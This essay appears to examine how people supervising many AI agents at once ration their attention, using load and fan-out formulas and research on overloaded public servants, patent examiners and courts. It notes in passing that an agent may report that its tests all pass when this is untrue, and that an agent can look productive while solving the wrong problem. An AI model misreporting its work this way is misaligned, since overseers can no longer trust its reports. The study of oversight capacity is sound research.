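# How Overloaded People Ration Their Attention When Supervising Many AI Agents

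## What does supervising many AI agents involve, and when does one person's attention run out?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most current agents combine a large language model with ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The software can also pause the loop at a checkpoint until a person approves the next action. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and stopping wrong or harmful actions.

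One overseer often has several agents working at once, and together they can produce more requests and text than anyone could examine. Public servants such as caseworkers, police officers and lower-court judges have a similar problem with their caseloads, and researchers have studied how they cope for more than fifty years. Whether that research applies to overseers depends partly on how overloaded they are, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that.

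### An overseer's hour

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the practice of running several agents at once with the example of a developer who has three coding agents open in three windows, one building a new website feature, one fixing a server bug and one writing tests. In an hour of this work, the developer might spend the first few minutes writing instructions. Then the bug-fixing agent reaches a command that would change a database, so a permission prompt appears, and the developer must approve or reject that command before it can run. While the developer is reading the prompt, the website agent stops with a question about the design. The third agent reports that its tests are finished and all pass, which may not be true. When the developer returns to the website agent, they have to work out what its question was about, and they later discover that the bug-fixing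 agent hit an error ten minutes ago and has done nothing since.

The scene is invented, but the problems in it are real. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents inside their own research organisation. One of them, who runs five or six agents at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Another had forgotten an agent's instructions by the time they returned to its window. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but people missed these signals most consistently.

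The developer is doing four different jobs in that hour, and it helps to keep them apart.

An overseer who approves single actions decides on each command before it runs. This can stop a harmful action in time, but it requires many decisions, and a single command often reveals little about its purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that compulsory approval of every action adds friction without necessarily making anything safer, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Approving a plan takes less attention, since one decision covers dozens of actions. But when a step fails, the agent changes to an approach the overseer hasn't approved.

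Watching work in progress lets the overseer interrupt at any point, provided they are looking at the right window at the right moment. Checking finished work can wait until the overseer has time, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and the output may be several hundred lines long.

### The load formula

For any of these jobs that arrives as separate requests, the load on the overseer is:

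agents × requests per agent per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600 = hours of review needed per hour

Suppose, for illustration, that one person oversees 20 agents, each agent sends 12 requests an hour, and a proper review takes 45 seconds. Every hour then brings 240 requests, which would take three hours to review. The overseer can review at most 80 of them in that hour, so at that rate at least 1,280 requests are left unreviewed after an eight-hour day.

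Something has to give, and the formula leaves five possibilities. Each one below is enough, by itself, to fit the example into a single hour of uninterrupted work:

| Way out | What it takes in the example |
|---|---|
| Skim | 15 seconds per request in place of 45 |
| Skip | Examine one request in three and answer the rest unread |
| Delay | Let each agent stand idle for ten minutes out of every fifteen |
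| Delegate | Hand 160 of the 240 requests to other people or to software |
| Send fewer requests | Four per agent per hour in place of 12, or six agents in place of 20 |

In the delay row, if an agent stops until it gets an answer, it cannot send its next request, which limits how long the queue can grow. An agent that would send 12 requests an hour without delays works for about five minutes between requests. An overseer who gives each of 20 agents 45 seconds in turn takes 15 minutes to get through them all, so each agent works for five minutes and waits for ten.

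Delay is easy to see because an idle agent is visible on the screen, but skimming and skipping are harder to detect. A log of approvals looks the same whether the overseer spent 45 seconds or two seconds on each request, so the measured approval rates discussed later need careful interpretation.

The formula also overestimates how many agents a person can supervise. It uses averages, although real requests come in bunches, and it assumes that a person can spend every minute of the hour reviewing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators' performance dropped markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) The operators in those studies weren't reviewing AI agents' requests, but if the same threshold applies, the overseer in the example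 has 42 usable minutes an hour, enough for 56 requests, or between four and five agents.

### Fan-out: how many machines can one person run?

Robotics researchers met this problem two decades earlier, and their name for the answer is fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below some acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going properly again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and hard to time.) Then:

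fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

Suppose a robot runs for ten minutes unattended and then needs two minutes of help. During those ten minutes, the person can help five other robots for two minutes each and return to the first just as it needs help again. Fan-out is therefore 1 + 10 ÷ 2 = 6. For the agents in the load example, which work for five minutes between 45-second reviews, fan-out is about 7.7. The load formula gives 6.7 because it assumes each agent sends 12 requests an hour, while fan-out accounts for the agent stopping during its review and so sending slightly fewer.

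Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what to do, and turning the plan into instructions. They suspected that the second part, regaining context after a switch, limits fan-out most, however capable the robots become, and they expected it to take longer as the number of robots grows. The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but that time probably rises with each robot added, so the formula makes large fleets look easier to supervise than they are.

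Data that Anthropic published in February 2026, as reported by The Decoder, suggest a realistic range of neglect times for an AI agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works without a human for a median of about 45 seconds at a stretch, and its longest stretches last over 45 minutes. The median stretch gives a fan-out of two if each review takes 45 seconds, while a 45-minute stretch gives ten if checking takes five minutes. The spread matters more than either number because it means that how many agents a person can run depends on the kind of work.

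Cummings and Mitchell added what the original formula lacked, the time a machine spends waiting for its operator. Some of this is queueing, because the operator is busy with another machine. The rest is time in which the machine needs help and the operator has not noticed. Both go into the denominator:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

In the ten-minute example, three minutes of waiting per round cut fan-out from six to three.

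To measure how long drones wait in practice, they had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones through two 30-minute missions. On average, drones spent 82 seconds in interaction, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds waiting for an operator who had not realised that anything was wrong. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting when the mission needed few changes of plan and 72% when it needed many. Including waiting time in the formula cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the operator's software. The 36% came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version, which pointed out future bottlenecks and recommended fixes, did badly under heavy load. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost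 track of the drones.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. I'd guess the main result is more robust, though 12 people alone aren't enough to establish it. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed describe the same problem of an agent stuck on a question that nobody had seen.

### Machines kept busy, errors missed

Fan-out measures throughput. A machine counts towards it as long as its performance, meaning its visible progress, stays above a minimum. Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged the weakness of this measure with the example of a robot that heads into a dead end at full speed. The robot scores well until it has to back out, because it is getting closer to its target. An AI agent that confidently solves the wrong problem, or deletes the wrong files without an error message, also has a long neglect time because it appears to be making progress.

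Interaction time has the same flaw. If the overseer in the load example stops reading and approves each request after five seconds, fan-out jumps from 7.7 to 61, even though supervision has not improved. Any organisation that sizes its teams by how many agents each person can keep running therefore rewards the quickest reviews, regardless of what they miss.

Some experimental evidence suggests that developers can get more done with agents without feeling more in control of them. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that helps developers plan parallel work, follow its progress and spot agents that need an answer. Sixteen developers did matched coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong.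 These last two results are self-reports, and the reported measures do not include a count of errors caught.

### How common is this in 2026?

Running several agents at once is common among heavy users, but there is little evidence about everyone else. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people, chosen for their extensive experience with parallel agents. Eight typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most that each had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who ran 20 cloud sessions on small, isolated jobs. They estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several agents in parallel, 49% with a single agent and 6% with no AI. For ordinary users, Anthropic puts the average time spent with Claude Code at 20 hours a week, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents they run at once.

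Anthropic's study of its own staff gives the best view of a whole organisation. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck and describe employees turning to "meta-work", which means building tools that make agents' activity visible and monitoring what the agents do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the study in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, writes that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Because this is a share of sessions, it does not show how much of their day employees spend managing agents.

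The same study found that agents were waiting for a human during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. That is higher than in the worked example, where 20 agents shared one overseer and each was idle two thirds of the time. Some of the waiting may come from sessions left open while people were away. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, pointed out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting for a careful review delays an agent's work, but an agent that never waits may be getting no review at all. Anthropic also sells the agents and has rebuilt its work around them, so its figures are better read as an early sign of how other companies may work than as an average.

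### Writing speed against reading speed

An overseer's load includes both an agent's requests and everything the agent wrote before making them. Long and colleagues collect measurements of writing and reading speeds from other studies. Coding agents produce between 33.9 and 46.8 tokens a second, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. An adult silently reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or roughly 5.3 tokens a second. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its overseer reads, and three agents together write about 19 to 26 times as fast. The gap is similar for code, which agents write at 140 to 200 lines a minute and a focused person can read at 20 to 40.

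On Anthropic's figures, an agent spends 20% of a session not waiting for a human. If it writes only during that time, it still averages at least 6.8 tokens a second over the whole session, which is more than a person can read even without pausing. This estimate combines numbers from different studies, so it is only good to an order of magnitude. Long and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single user task. Reading that takes over 13 minutes, and checking it is harder, since a person can read a page of code at normal speed without knowing whether it is correct.

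The gap also exists outside programming. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

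## How do overloaded public servants cope with too many cases?

In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and lower-court judges cope with too much work in similar ways, even though their jobs are very different. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who constantly deal with citizens in person, have a fair amount of independence on the job, and can seriously affect those citizens' lives. A caseworker who decides whether a family gets welfare payments fits this definition, but a clerk who files the decision without ever meeting the family does not.

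The paper grew into a book, Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which also covers social workers, public lawyers and health workers. Both works combine field studies of particular courts, schools and police forces, many by other researchers. They are good evidence that each habit exists and of how it works, but they don't measure how common it is or how much decisions change as caseloads grow.

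### A job that nobody can do properly

The theory applies to street-level bureaucrats who work under three conditions. One is a shortage of resources such as staff, time and information. For example, a police officer breaking up a bar fight may arrest both people because there is no time to find out who started it.

Another pressure is threat, or a challenge to the worker's authority. Police officers spend most of their time on tasks that aren't dangerous, but violence could come from any direction, and they behave accordingly. Teachers worry about losing control of the classroom. Judges are fairly safe from physical harm, but senior judges press them to clear the backlog.

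The remaining condition is that people expect vague, contradictory or impossible things of the worker. Citizens want a judge to hear each case on its merits, but the judge's superiors want the calendar to keep moving. Police officers are told to treat everyone impartially, but also to clear motorcycle gangs out of a particular part of town.

Where these conditions are weak, Lipsky expected the theory to fit less well. For example, lawyers whose office encouraged them to take only four or five cases at a time would behave differently from lawyers with far more. The book adds several conditions to the original three, including that demand for a free service tends to grow with supply and that most clients have nowhere else to go. A welfare office that treats claimants badly may lose some, but it doesn't suffer as a shop would from losing customers, because other claimants take their places.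 Its staff therefore feel pressure from the size of the backlog but very little from the claimants themselves.

### How a habit becomes the policy

Lipsky's central claim is that the routines and devices workers invent to cope with their work "effectively become the public policies they carry out". One legal services office might officially accept only emergencies, while another in the same city accepts everyone but its lawyers privately decide to work mainly on the neediest clients. Both offices give the public much the same service, but only the first has a written policy describing it.

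Routine procedures can undermine a policy even when nobody opposes it. In the late 1960s, the American life insurance industry promised to fund investment in poor Black neighbourhoods. Its staff processed the loan applications using their existing procedures, which tended to favour people who could have borrowed the money anyway.

Lipsky didn't blame any of this on laziness, and he believed that most workers who say they are doing their best under the circumstances are telling the truth. But their best has to include giving many cases less than the official standard. He doubted that hiring better-educated people would change much, because recruits' attitudes shift once they run into the problems of the work. Some idealistic teachers and lawyers also quit when they find that they can't do what they trained for, leaving behind the colleagues who are least bothered by the compromise.

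### Deciding faster

The simplest response to a full docket is to spend less time on each case. Lipsky cites an observer who found that one court, which heard both serious and minor criminal charges, handled 72% of its cases in a minute or less. The figure covers only one court and doesn't show how many of those cases needed more time. But a minute is too short to learn much about a defendant, and Lipsky's earlier paper describes lower-court judges who decided on bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background.

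To work at that speed, people rely on simplifications, which are mental shortcuts such as a judge's idea of a typical shoplifter. They also rely on routines, such as asking every client the same questions in the same order.

A routine saves effort but limits what the worker can find out. Carl Hosticka studied how lawyers interviewed clients in two legal services offices. The lawyers went through a general intake form, then a more detailed one that the office secretary had chosen as most likely to fit the case. Clients kept trying to tell their stories in their own way, but the lawyers brought them back to the form. In an average 35-minute interview, lawyers interrupted 10.4 times and clients 3.8 times, and 94% of the lawyers' utterances served to control the topic.

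A lawyer who asks only the questions on the form will mostly hear answers that fit the form. An unusual case then looks like an ordinary one, so the lawyer has no reason to suspect that the interview missed anything.

In a similar way, acting on a simplification can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Police officers who expect young Black people to commit crimes watch them more closely, arrest more of them as a result, and take the arrests as confirmation. Lipsky thought workers would simplify even in a society without prejudice, because they need to sort people quickly, but that in practice they borrow the stereotypes around them. This helps explain why clients sincerely see bias in what workers just as sincerely see as a neutral response to the demands of the job.

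A single memorable case can be enough to make workers keep using a shortcut. An officer who draws a gun too readily may cite a colleague who once failed to draw and died. Lipsky expected workers who fear for their safety to use such shortcuts more often than the actual danger justifies, because one failure can be fatal and they can't tell beforehand which encounter will be dangerous.

### Making people wait

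Workers and their agencies can also reduce the number of people who reach them. Public services rarely charge money, but they can put people off by demanding time and effort. One New York welfare office closed its doors at noon because its staff couldn't process any more applicants that day. In Boston, housing inspectors could drop a complaint after three failed attempts to reach the tenant, and some learned to telephone when the tenant was probably out.

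Lower courts commonly tell 50 to 100 defendants to appear at the same hour, which ensures that the judge always has someone to hear. The defendants may wait most of the day. Someone facing a minor charge may then plead guilty just to avoid another such wait, before anyone has examined the evidence.

It is hard to tell from an agency's figures how these burdens affect clients. New York City cut the acceptance rate for new welfare cases at seven centres by 17%, partly by checking claims more carefully and partly by demanding more documents. The checks may have kept out people who didn't qualify, but the paperwork may also have stopped some who did. In one legal services programme, about 40% of eligible clients with an appointment for the following week didn't turn up. This left the lawyers with fewer clients, but some of those people may have solved their problem by then, and others may have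 decided that the office wasn't going to help.

Workers also protect their time in less visible ways. An inspector who finishes early usually gets another inspection, so inspectors have little reason to hurry. Police officers often delay reporting that a call is over until they have caught up on paperwork, and dispatchers tolerate it. Lipsky saw this as a sensible reserve against sudden surges in work, although it looks like slacking to the people waiting.

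Clients can also wait without knowing it after their cases have been accepted. A legal services lawyer who officially represents 80 to 100 people may be actively working on only a dozen or so of their cases. The lawyer treats the rest as inactive, often more for lack of time than because of anything about the clients.

Whether a case gets into the active group depends on the worker's other cases. *Holistic Effects in Social Control Decision Making* points out that social workers and probation officers weigh the needs of each case against the rest of their caseload. A missed appointment might therefore prompt a phone call in a quiet month and nothing in a busy one, even though the client's situation is the same.

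### Picking the likely successes

Workers who can't serve everybody may choose the clients most likely to succeed by the agency's own measure. Lipsky called this creaming, and argued that it happens even when the rules promise everyone an equal chance or the policy favours people with poor prospects.

In the 1960s, Upward Bound, an American programme that prepared disadvantaged students for college, encouraged its local directors to admit high-risk students. But the available records didn't show who was high-risk, and students qualified if they were poor, Black and at a weak school. Local projects often took students with reasonable grades and passed over others whose chances were probably worse. When those students reached college, nobody could tell whether this was because of the project's teaching or its choice of students.

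Performance measures strengthen the temptation to favour easy cases. While the sociologist Peter Blau was studying an employment agency, its superiors began to judge it by the share of people it placed in jobs. The counsellors then focused on applicants who were easy to place and neglected the rest. Lipsky took this as an example of a general rule that behaviour in an organisation drifts towards whatever the organisation measures. Police officers can fill a traffic-ticket quota in a single day, or lower the figures for serious crime by recording burglaries as larcenies. Housing inspectors can visit more buildings if they look less carefully at each one. These practices improve the figures but leave managers knowing less than before about how the work is going.

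Not everyone regards creaming as a fault. In *How to Segment Social Services*, a commentary published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, Eide argues that people with moderate needs also have a claim on public help, and that separate programmes often serve them better. This is a reasonable argument for openly designing a service for a particular group. It is a weaker excuse for a worker who quietly favours people with moderate needs in a programme meant for the hardest cases, because nobody can debate a choice they don't know about. Coulton and Rosenberg (1981) assessed queueing, creaming and triage against John Stuart Mill's and John Rawls's theories of justice. They complained that social agencies ration almost entirely by intuition, political expedience and tradition.

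### Borrowing someone else's judgment

A worker can also pass a decision to somebody else while remaining officially responsible for it. Lipsky used the term "screening" for cases where a more junior employee uses discretion in the worker's place. For example, a receptionist who tells a caller that it isn't worth applying has in effect refused the application, and the caseworker may never learn about it.

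Rubber-stamping happens when the official responsible for a case accepts someone else's judgment without making an independent assessment. Lipsky gives the example of juvenile court judges who acted on "undigested reports" from police and probation officers, who had in effect decided the case before the hearing. The later book mentions hospital doctors who informally let ward attendants decide doses.

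Some reliance on the probation officer is sensible, since an officer who has met the family may well know more about it than the judge does. But the procedure appears to include two assessments when it includes only one. The judge's signature gives the officer's mistakes more authority without making them less likely.

Referral moves the case to another office. Judges who wanted to spare defendants a harsh prison sent them to court psychiatrists, who had extremely little time to diagnose them. This let the judges avoid a difficult decision, but it didn't give anyone enough time to make it properly. Similarly, a police department that sets up a community relations unit gives its most persistent critics somewhere to take their complaints. Lipsky argued that such units also relieve the pressure on the rest of the department to change its behavior.

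### Redefining the job

Even when they save time, public servants can't do everything the job demands, so they also find ways to live with the shortfall. A public defender who can't take every case to trial picks a few to fight and settles the others as well as possible. A teacher who can't teach the whole class decides that at least the bright children should learn something. Both have narrowed the job to one they can succeed at, and succeeding with a few people reassures them that they can still do it well.

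Professional standards require legal services lawyers to pursue each client's case fully. If they did that for everyone, they would soon have no time for new clients, but if they do less, poor people get weaker representation than the rich can buy. Staff at the Roxbury Multi-Service Center in Boston faced a similar pressure. They stretched out interviews to put off the next client, and scheduled home visits when they would otherwise have had to take new cases. The clients they were seeing may have got better service, but other people had to wait longer.

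Lipsky objects to giving good service to a few people mainly because the public can't judge the choice. Supervisors and taxpayers think the worker is trying to serve everyone, so they have no opportunity to ask whether the worker chose the right people. Workers also tend to resist giving up these private versions of the job, because the strain would return and because criticism of a routine can sound like criticism of the whole job.

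Public servants also cope by denying that they have any choice. Saying "It's the law" ends an argument with a client and spares the worker from wondering whether an exception was possible. Agencies sometimes make the denial true by taking the choice away. In the late 1960s, the welfare rights movement pressed caseworkers to use their discretion to give many more claimants special grants for furniture and other items. Welfare departments across the United States responded by abolishing the grants. Caseworkers lost some of their power to help, but they no longer had to choose between helping people and controlling spending.

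### Do workers cope at their clients' expense?

Almost every habit described so far leaves some clients worse off. Zacka observes in *When the State Meets the Street* that critics of bureaucracy usually write from the client's point of view and leave out the bureaucrat's. The research as a whole gives a less bleak picture of what workers do under pressure.

*Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers, Vink and Musheno, 2015) systematically reviews studies of frontline public servants published between 1981 and 2014. The review followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for finding and selecting studies, and counted only what workers did while dealing with clients. It sorts these behaviors into nine ways of coping, in three families.

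Workers who move towards clients try to help them despite the pressure. They bend or break rules, give some clients priority, look for lasting solutions, or use their own time and money. Workers who move away from clients ration the service or deal with everyone in a routine way. Those who move against clients apply rules rigidly or act aggressively. Moving towards clients accounted for a little over two fifths of the instances of coping in the literature, moving away for slightly under two fifths, and moving against for about a fifth.

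The review found many examples of overloaded workers taking on extra work or risk for a client, which complicates Lipsky's account. Most of the habits on Lipsky's list keep clients at a distance or hold them to the rules, and workers who coped mainly by protecting themselves would seldom do more for a client than they had to. Lipsky's own book includes examples of workers helping clients in this way. When New York State introduced severe mandatory sentences for drug dealers, the law also applied to addicts in treatment who occasionally sold a dose of their methadone, and they now faced life imprisonment. The district attorney Richard Kuh charged them with lesser crimes, for which the punishment seemed fair.

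However, the proportions reflect how often researchers wrote about each way of coping, not how workers divide their time. A teacher who pays for a pupil's lunch is more likely to get into a study than one who hands out the same worksheet every year. The review also leaves out coping that happens only in a worker's head, including much of the private redefinition of the job. And it counts giving some clients priority as moving towards clients, although an extra hour for one person may mean an hour less for the others. Lipsky would have called some of this behaviour good service for a few. The review is therefore strong evidence that workers don't simply retreat from clients under pressure, but weak evidence that clients as a group benefit.

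*Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (Maynard-Moody and Musheno, 2003) suggests why overloaded people would go out of their way to help. It draws on stories that police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors told about their work. These workers saw themselves as serving people rather than the state, whereas scholars had usually treated them as agents of the state who apply or adapt its rules. The workers talked mostly about the person in front of them and what that person deserved, and they treated the rules as something to use or work around once they had decided.

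This accounts for rule-breaking that saves the worker no time, but it doesn't always help clients. Workers who judge character may do a great deal for someone they consider worthy and very little for someone they don't. The evidence is also workers' descriptions of themselves, and the book and the review aren't entirely independent, since Musheno is an author of both. Both still agree with Lipsky that a worker's own unwritten judgment often decides who gets attention. The worker's motive, whether self-protection or kindness to someone else, matters little to a client who has been put last.

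The table sets out the habits that Lipsky described, with the pressure that usually brings each one on.

| Habit | What triggers it | What it saves | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifications and routines | Too little time or information for each case | Fact-finding and thought | People with unusual cases, or who fit a stereotype |
| Queues and other costs | More applicants than staff can see | Staff time | People who can't wait, or who give up |
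| Inactive cases | More open cases than one person can work on | Work on low-priority cases | Clients who think that someone is working on their case |
| Creaming | Pressure to show success | Effort on cases that may fail | People with the hardest problems |
| Drift towards measures | Managers who judge by what is easy to count | Effort on uncounted work | People whose needs don't show up in the figures |
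| Screening | Too many people seeking a decision | The decision-maker's attention | People whom junior staff wrongly turn away |
| Rubber-stamping | A ready-made judgment from someone else | A second assessment | People whom the first assessor got wrong |
| Referral | A difficult case or a persistent complaint | An awkward decision | People who go from office to office |
| Good service for a few | A standard that nobody can meet for everyone | The worker's belief in doing the job well | Everyone outside the chosen few |
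| Denial of discretion | A request for an exception | Argument and self-reproach | People who had a good case for one |

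## How far does caseload pressure change the decisions people make?

Lipsky's field studies don't show how many decisions come out differently when officials are overloaded. A busy office may also have different cases, staff and rules from a quiet one, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of workload. For instance, a court's caseload may grow for twenty years while a smaller share of appeals succeed, only because the extra appeals are weak. To measure the effect of workload, researchers need a change in workload that is unrelated to the merits of the cases.

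### Patent examiners with half the time

Examiners at the US Patent Office decide whether an invention is new enough, and different enough from what already exists, to deserve a patent. They spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The office sets the time allowed per application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by 10% to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence inventions gets 45.1 hours per application at GS-7, a junior grade, and 23.4 hours at GS-14. Managers enforce these limits through quotas that they check every two weeks, so a promoted examiner must finish more applications in the same working time.

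Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. Their main analysis covers almost 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better inventions. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman found no meaningful change in the share of applications that inventors had already filed in Europe or Japan as examiners rose through the grades.

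Individual examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. Their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7. The office granted 68% of applications overall. Examiners also gain experience as they rise, and the difference is 10.3 points after accounting separately for years of service. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7.

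Promotion changes more than the time allowance, though. It also raises pay, but examiners get pay rises within a grade too, without losing time, and their grant rates eventually fall during those years. Supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. After the last two promotions, examiners can sign off their own work, so they might grant more because nobody is checking it. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't formally change supervision, but they concede that supervisors may informally relax their oversight.

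They also found that promotion reduced rejections for obviousness the most. These take the longest to prepare, because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step. This fits a shortage of time, although an examiner who was slacking might also drop the most tedious work. Better evidence is that grant rates jumped at each promotion and then drifted down the longer the examiner stayed in the grade. Supervision could explain this only if supervisors relaxed suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tightened up again. More likely, examiners lost time and gradually learned to manage with less.

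Granting more patents doesn't necessarily mean making more mistakes, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the extra patents were worse. They looked at about 172,000 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Of these inventions, 44% were accepted by both foreign offices. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners. The foreign offices also make mistakes, so this doesn't prove that any particular patent was invalid. But the rate could hardly have fallen unless the extra patents were weaker than the rest.

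### A flood of immigration cases

In early 2002, the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions on asylum and deportation. Huang (2011) reports in *Lightened Scrutiny* that the board then extended a "streamlined" procedure to most of its cases. One member usually decided each case, instead of three, and could uphold the immigration judge's decision without giving reasons. The board doubled its output almost immediately, and more than half of its decisions were unexplained summary orders.

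The evidence that workload changed the board's own decisions is weak. Huang writes that more of its decisions upheld deportation, but a board that doubles its output will uphold more deportations even if it is no harsher than before. The reform also changed who decided and what they had to write, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Politics may also have affected the decisions, since board members are Justice Department employees and, as SCOTUSblog notes, receive policy directives that change with the administration. The board is still under pressure. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the number of pending appeals rose by 58%, to almost a quarter of a million, while the board had fewer members to decide them.

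The streamlining produced a much cleaner test in the federal appeals courts. People who lost at the board could appeal directly to these courts, and far more of them began to do so. About three quarters of the cases behind the surge came from the areas covered by two courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while those of the other circuits changed little.

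Huang looked at the outcomes of civil appeals, on subjects such as contracts, copyright and employment, and ignored those of the immigration cases because the quality of those cases had obviously changed. Civil appeals come from the district courts, which immigration cases bypass, so the surge could affect them only by taking up the appeals courts' time.

Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned district court rulings, at least in part, in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower than they otherwise would have been, so roughly a third of the appeals that would have succeeded were failing. The rate in the other circuits stayed fairly flat. If Huang is right, some people lost appeals they would otherwise have won because an agency clearing its backlog had added to the courts' caseloads.

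Only two courts were flooded, so something else that affected both at the same time could explain the results. An earlier crisis makes this less likely. Between 1996 and 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 judgeships fell vacant while the Senate stalled on replacements. Civil reversals dropped, then rebounded once new judges arrived. A change in the judges' politics can't easily explain both the drop and the rebound, because the departures and the new appointments each made the court more Democratic.

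Judge John Gibbons wondered in 1989 whether appeals courts had become more productive partly by deferring more to the courts they supervised. Judge Richard Posner made a similar suggestion in 1996, but later wrote that the courts had absorbed their growing caseloads "relatively painlessly". Huang's results favour the earlier view, but his data describe whole courts, so they can't show whether judges read less carefully, staff lawyers filtered out more arguments, or fewer cases got a hearing.

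Huang's results don't show that the courts made more mistakes. An appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think. A court that has lost that time may be right to trust the trial judge more, and Huang warns that forcing it to overturn more rulings could introduce errors. Still, the courts announced no change to their legal standards, so neither the litigants nor the Supreme Court could easily tell that an appeal had become harder to win.

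### The last restaurant of the day

Pressure can also build within a single day. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. At that rate, an inspector on the fourth visit of the day misses about one in eleven of the violations they would have cited on the first. Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer violations when the visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time.

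The decline only shows that inspectors missed violations if the restaurants they visited later were no cleaner. Inspectors had limited control over their schedules, because they had to visit restaurants in order of due date and group nearby ones together. Ibanez and Toffel also tested whether inspectors left cleaner restaurants until later, and found that this didn't explain the decline. They assume that inspectors overlook real violations but don't invent them, because a citation needs evidence.

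The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that better scheduling could uncover 11% more violations. That overstates the effect of a long day, because it also assumes a doubling of a separate effect, in which inspectors become stricter after visiting a badly run establishment. The daily counts in Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* imply that the average inspection had only about one other before it that day, so by a rough calculation, removing the 3.15% penalty for successive visits alone would add about 3% to the violations cited. This is much smaller than the effect on patents or appeals. The study also concerns the order of work within a day rather than the total amount, so it can't show what would happen if every inspector had twice as many restaurants to visit.

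### Were the parole judges tired?

Ibanez and Toffel drew on a better-known study of eight Israeli parole judges by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011). The judges became more likely to refuse parole as they made more rulings through the day, though a food break weakened the trend. Danziger and colleagues concluded that repeated decisions wore the judges down and pushed them towards refusal as the easier choice.

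Critics responded that the order and scheduling of cases could produce the same pattern. Suppose prisoners without lawyers tend to come up at the end of a session and have weaker applications or present them less well. Refusals would then rise before every break and fall after it, even if the judges never got tired. A judge who knows that a hearing will be long might also save it until after lunch. If long hearings more often end in parole, the break will seem to have made the judge more generous.

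The patent study is less open to this objection because supervisors assign most applications at random. Huang avoids it by studying cases unrelated to the surge. Ibanez and Toffel's study is partly protected, because the inspectors had little control over the order of their visits, though that order wasn't random.

Even if cases came in random order, the decisions wouldn't be enough to show fatigue. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) in which judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires were more likely to accept a case right after rejecting one, and to reject a case right after accepting one. One decision can therefore influence the next without anybody being tired, and researchers can't distinguish this effect from fatigue using only a record of decisions and times.

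### Overrides as a limited budget

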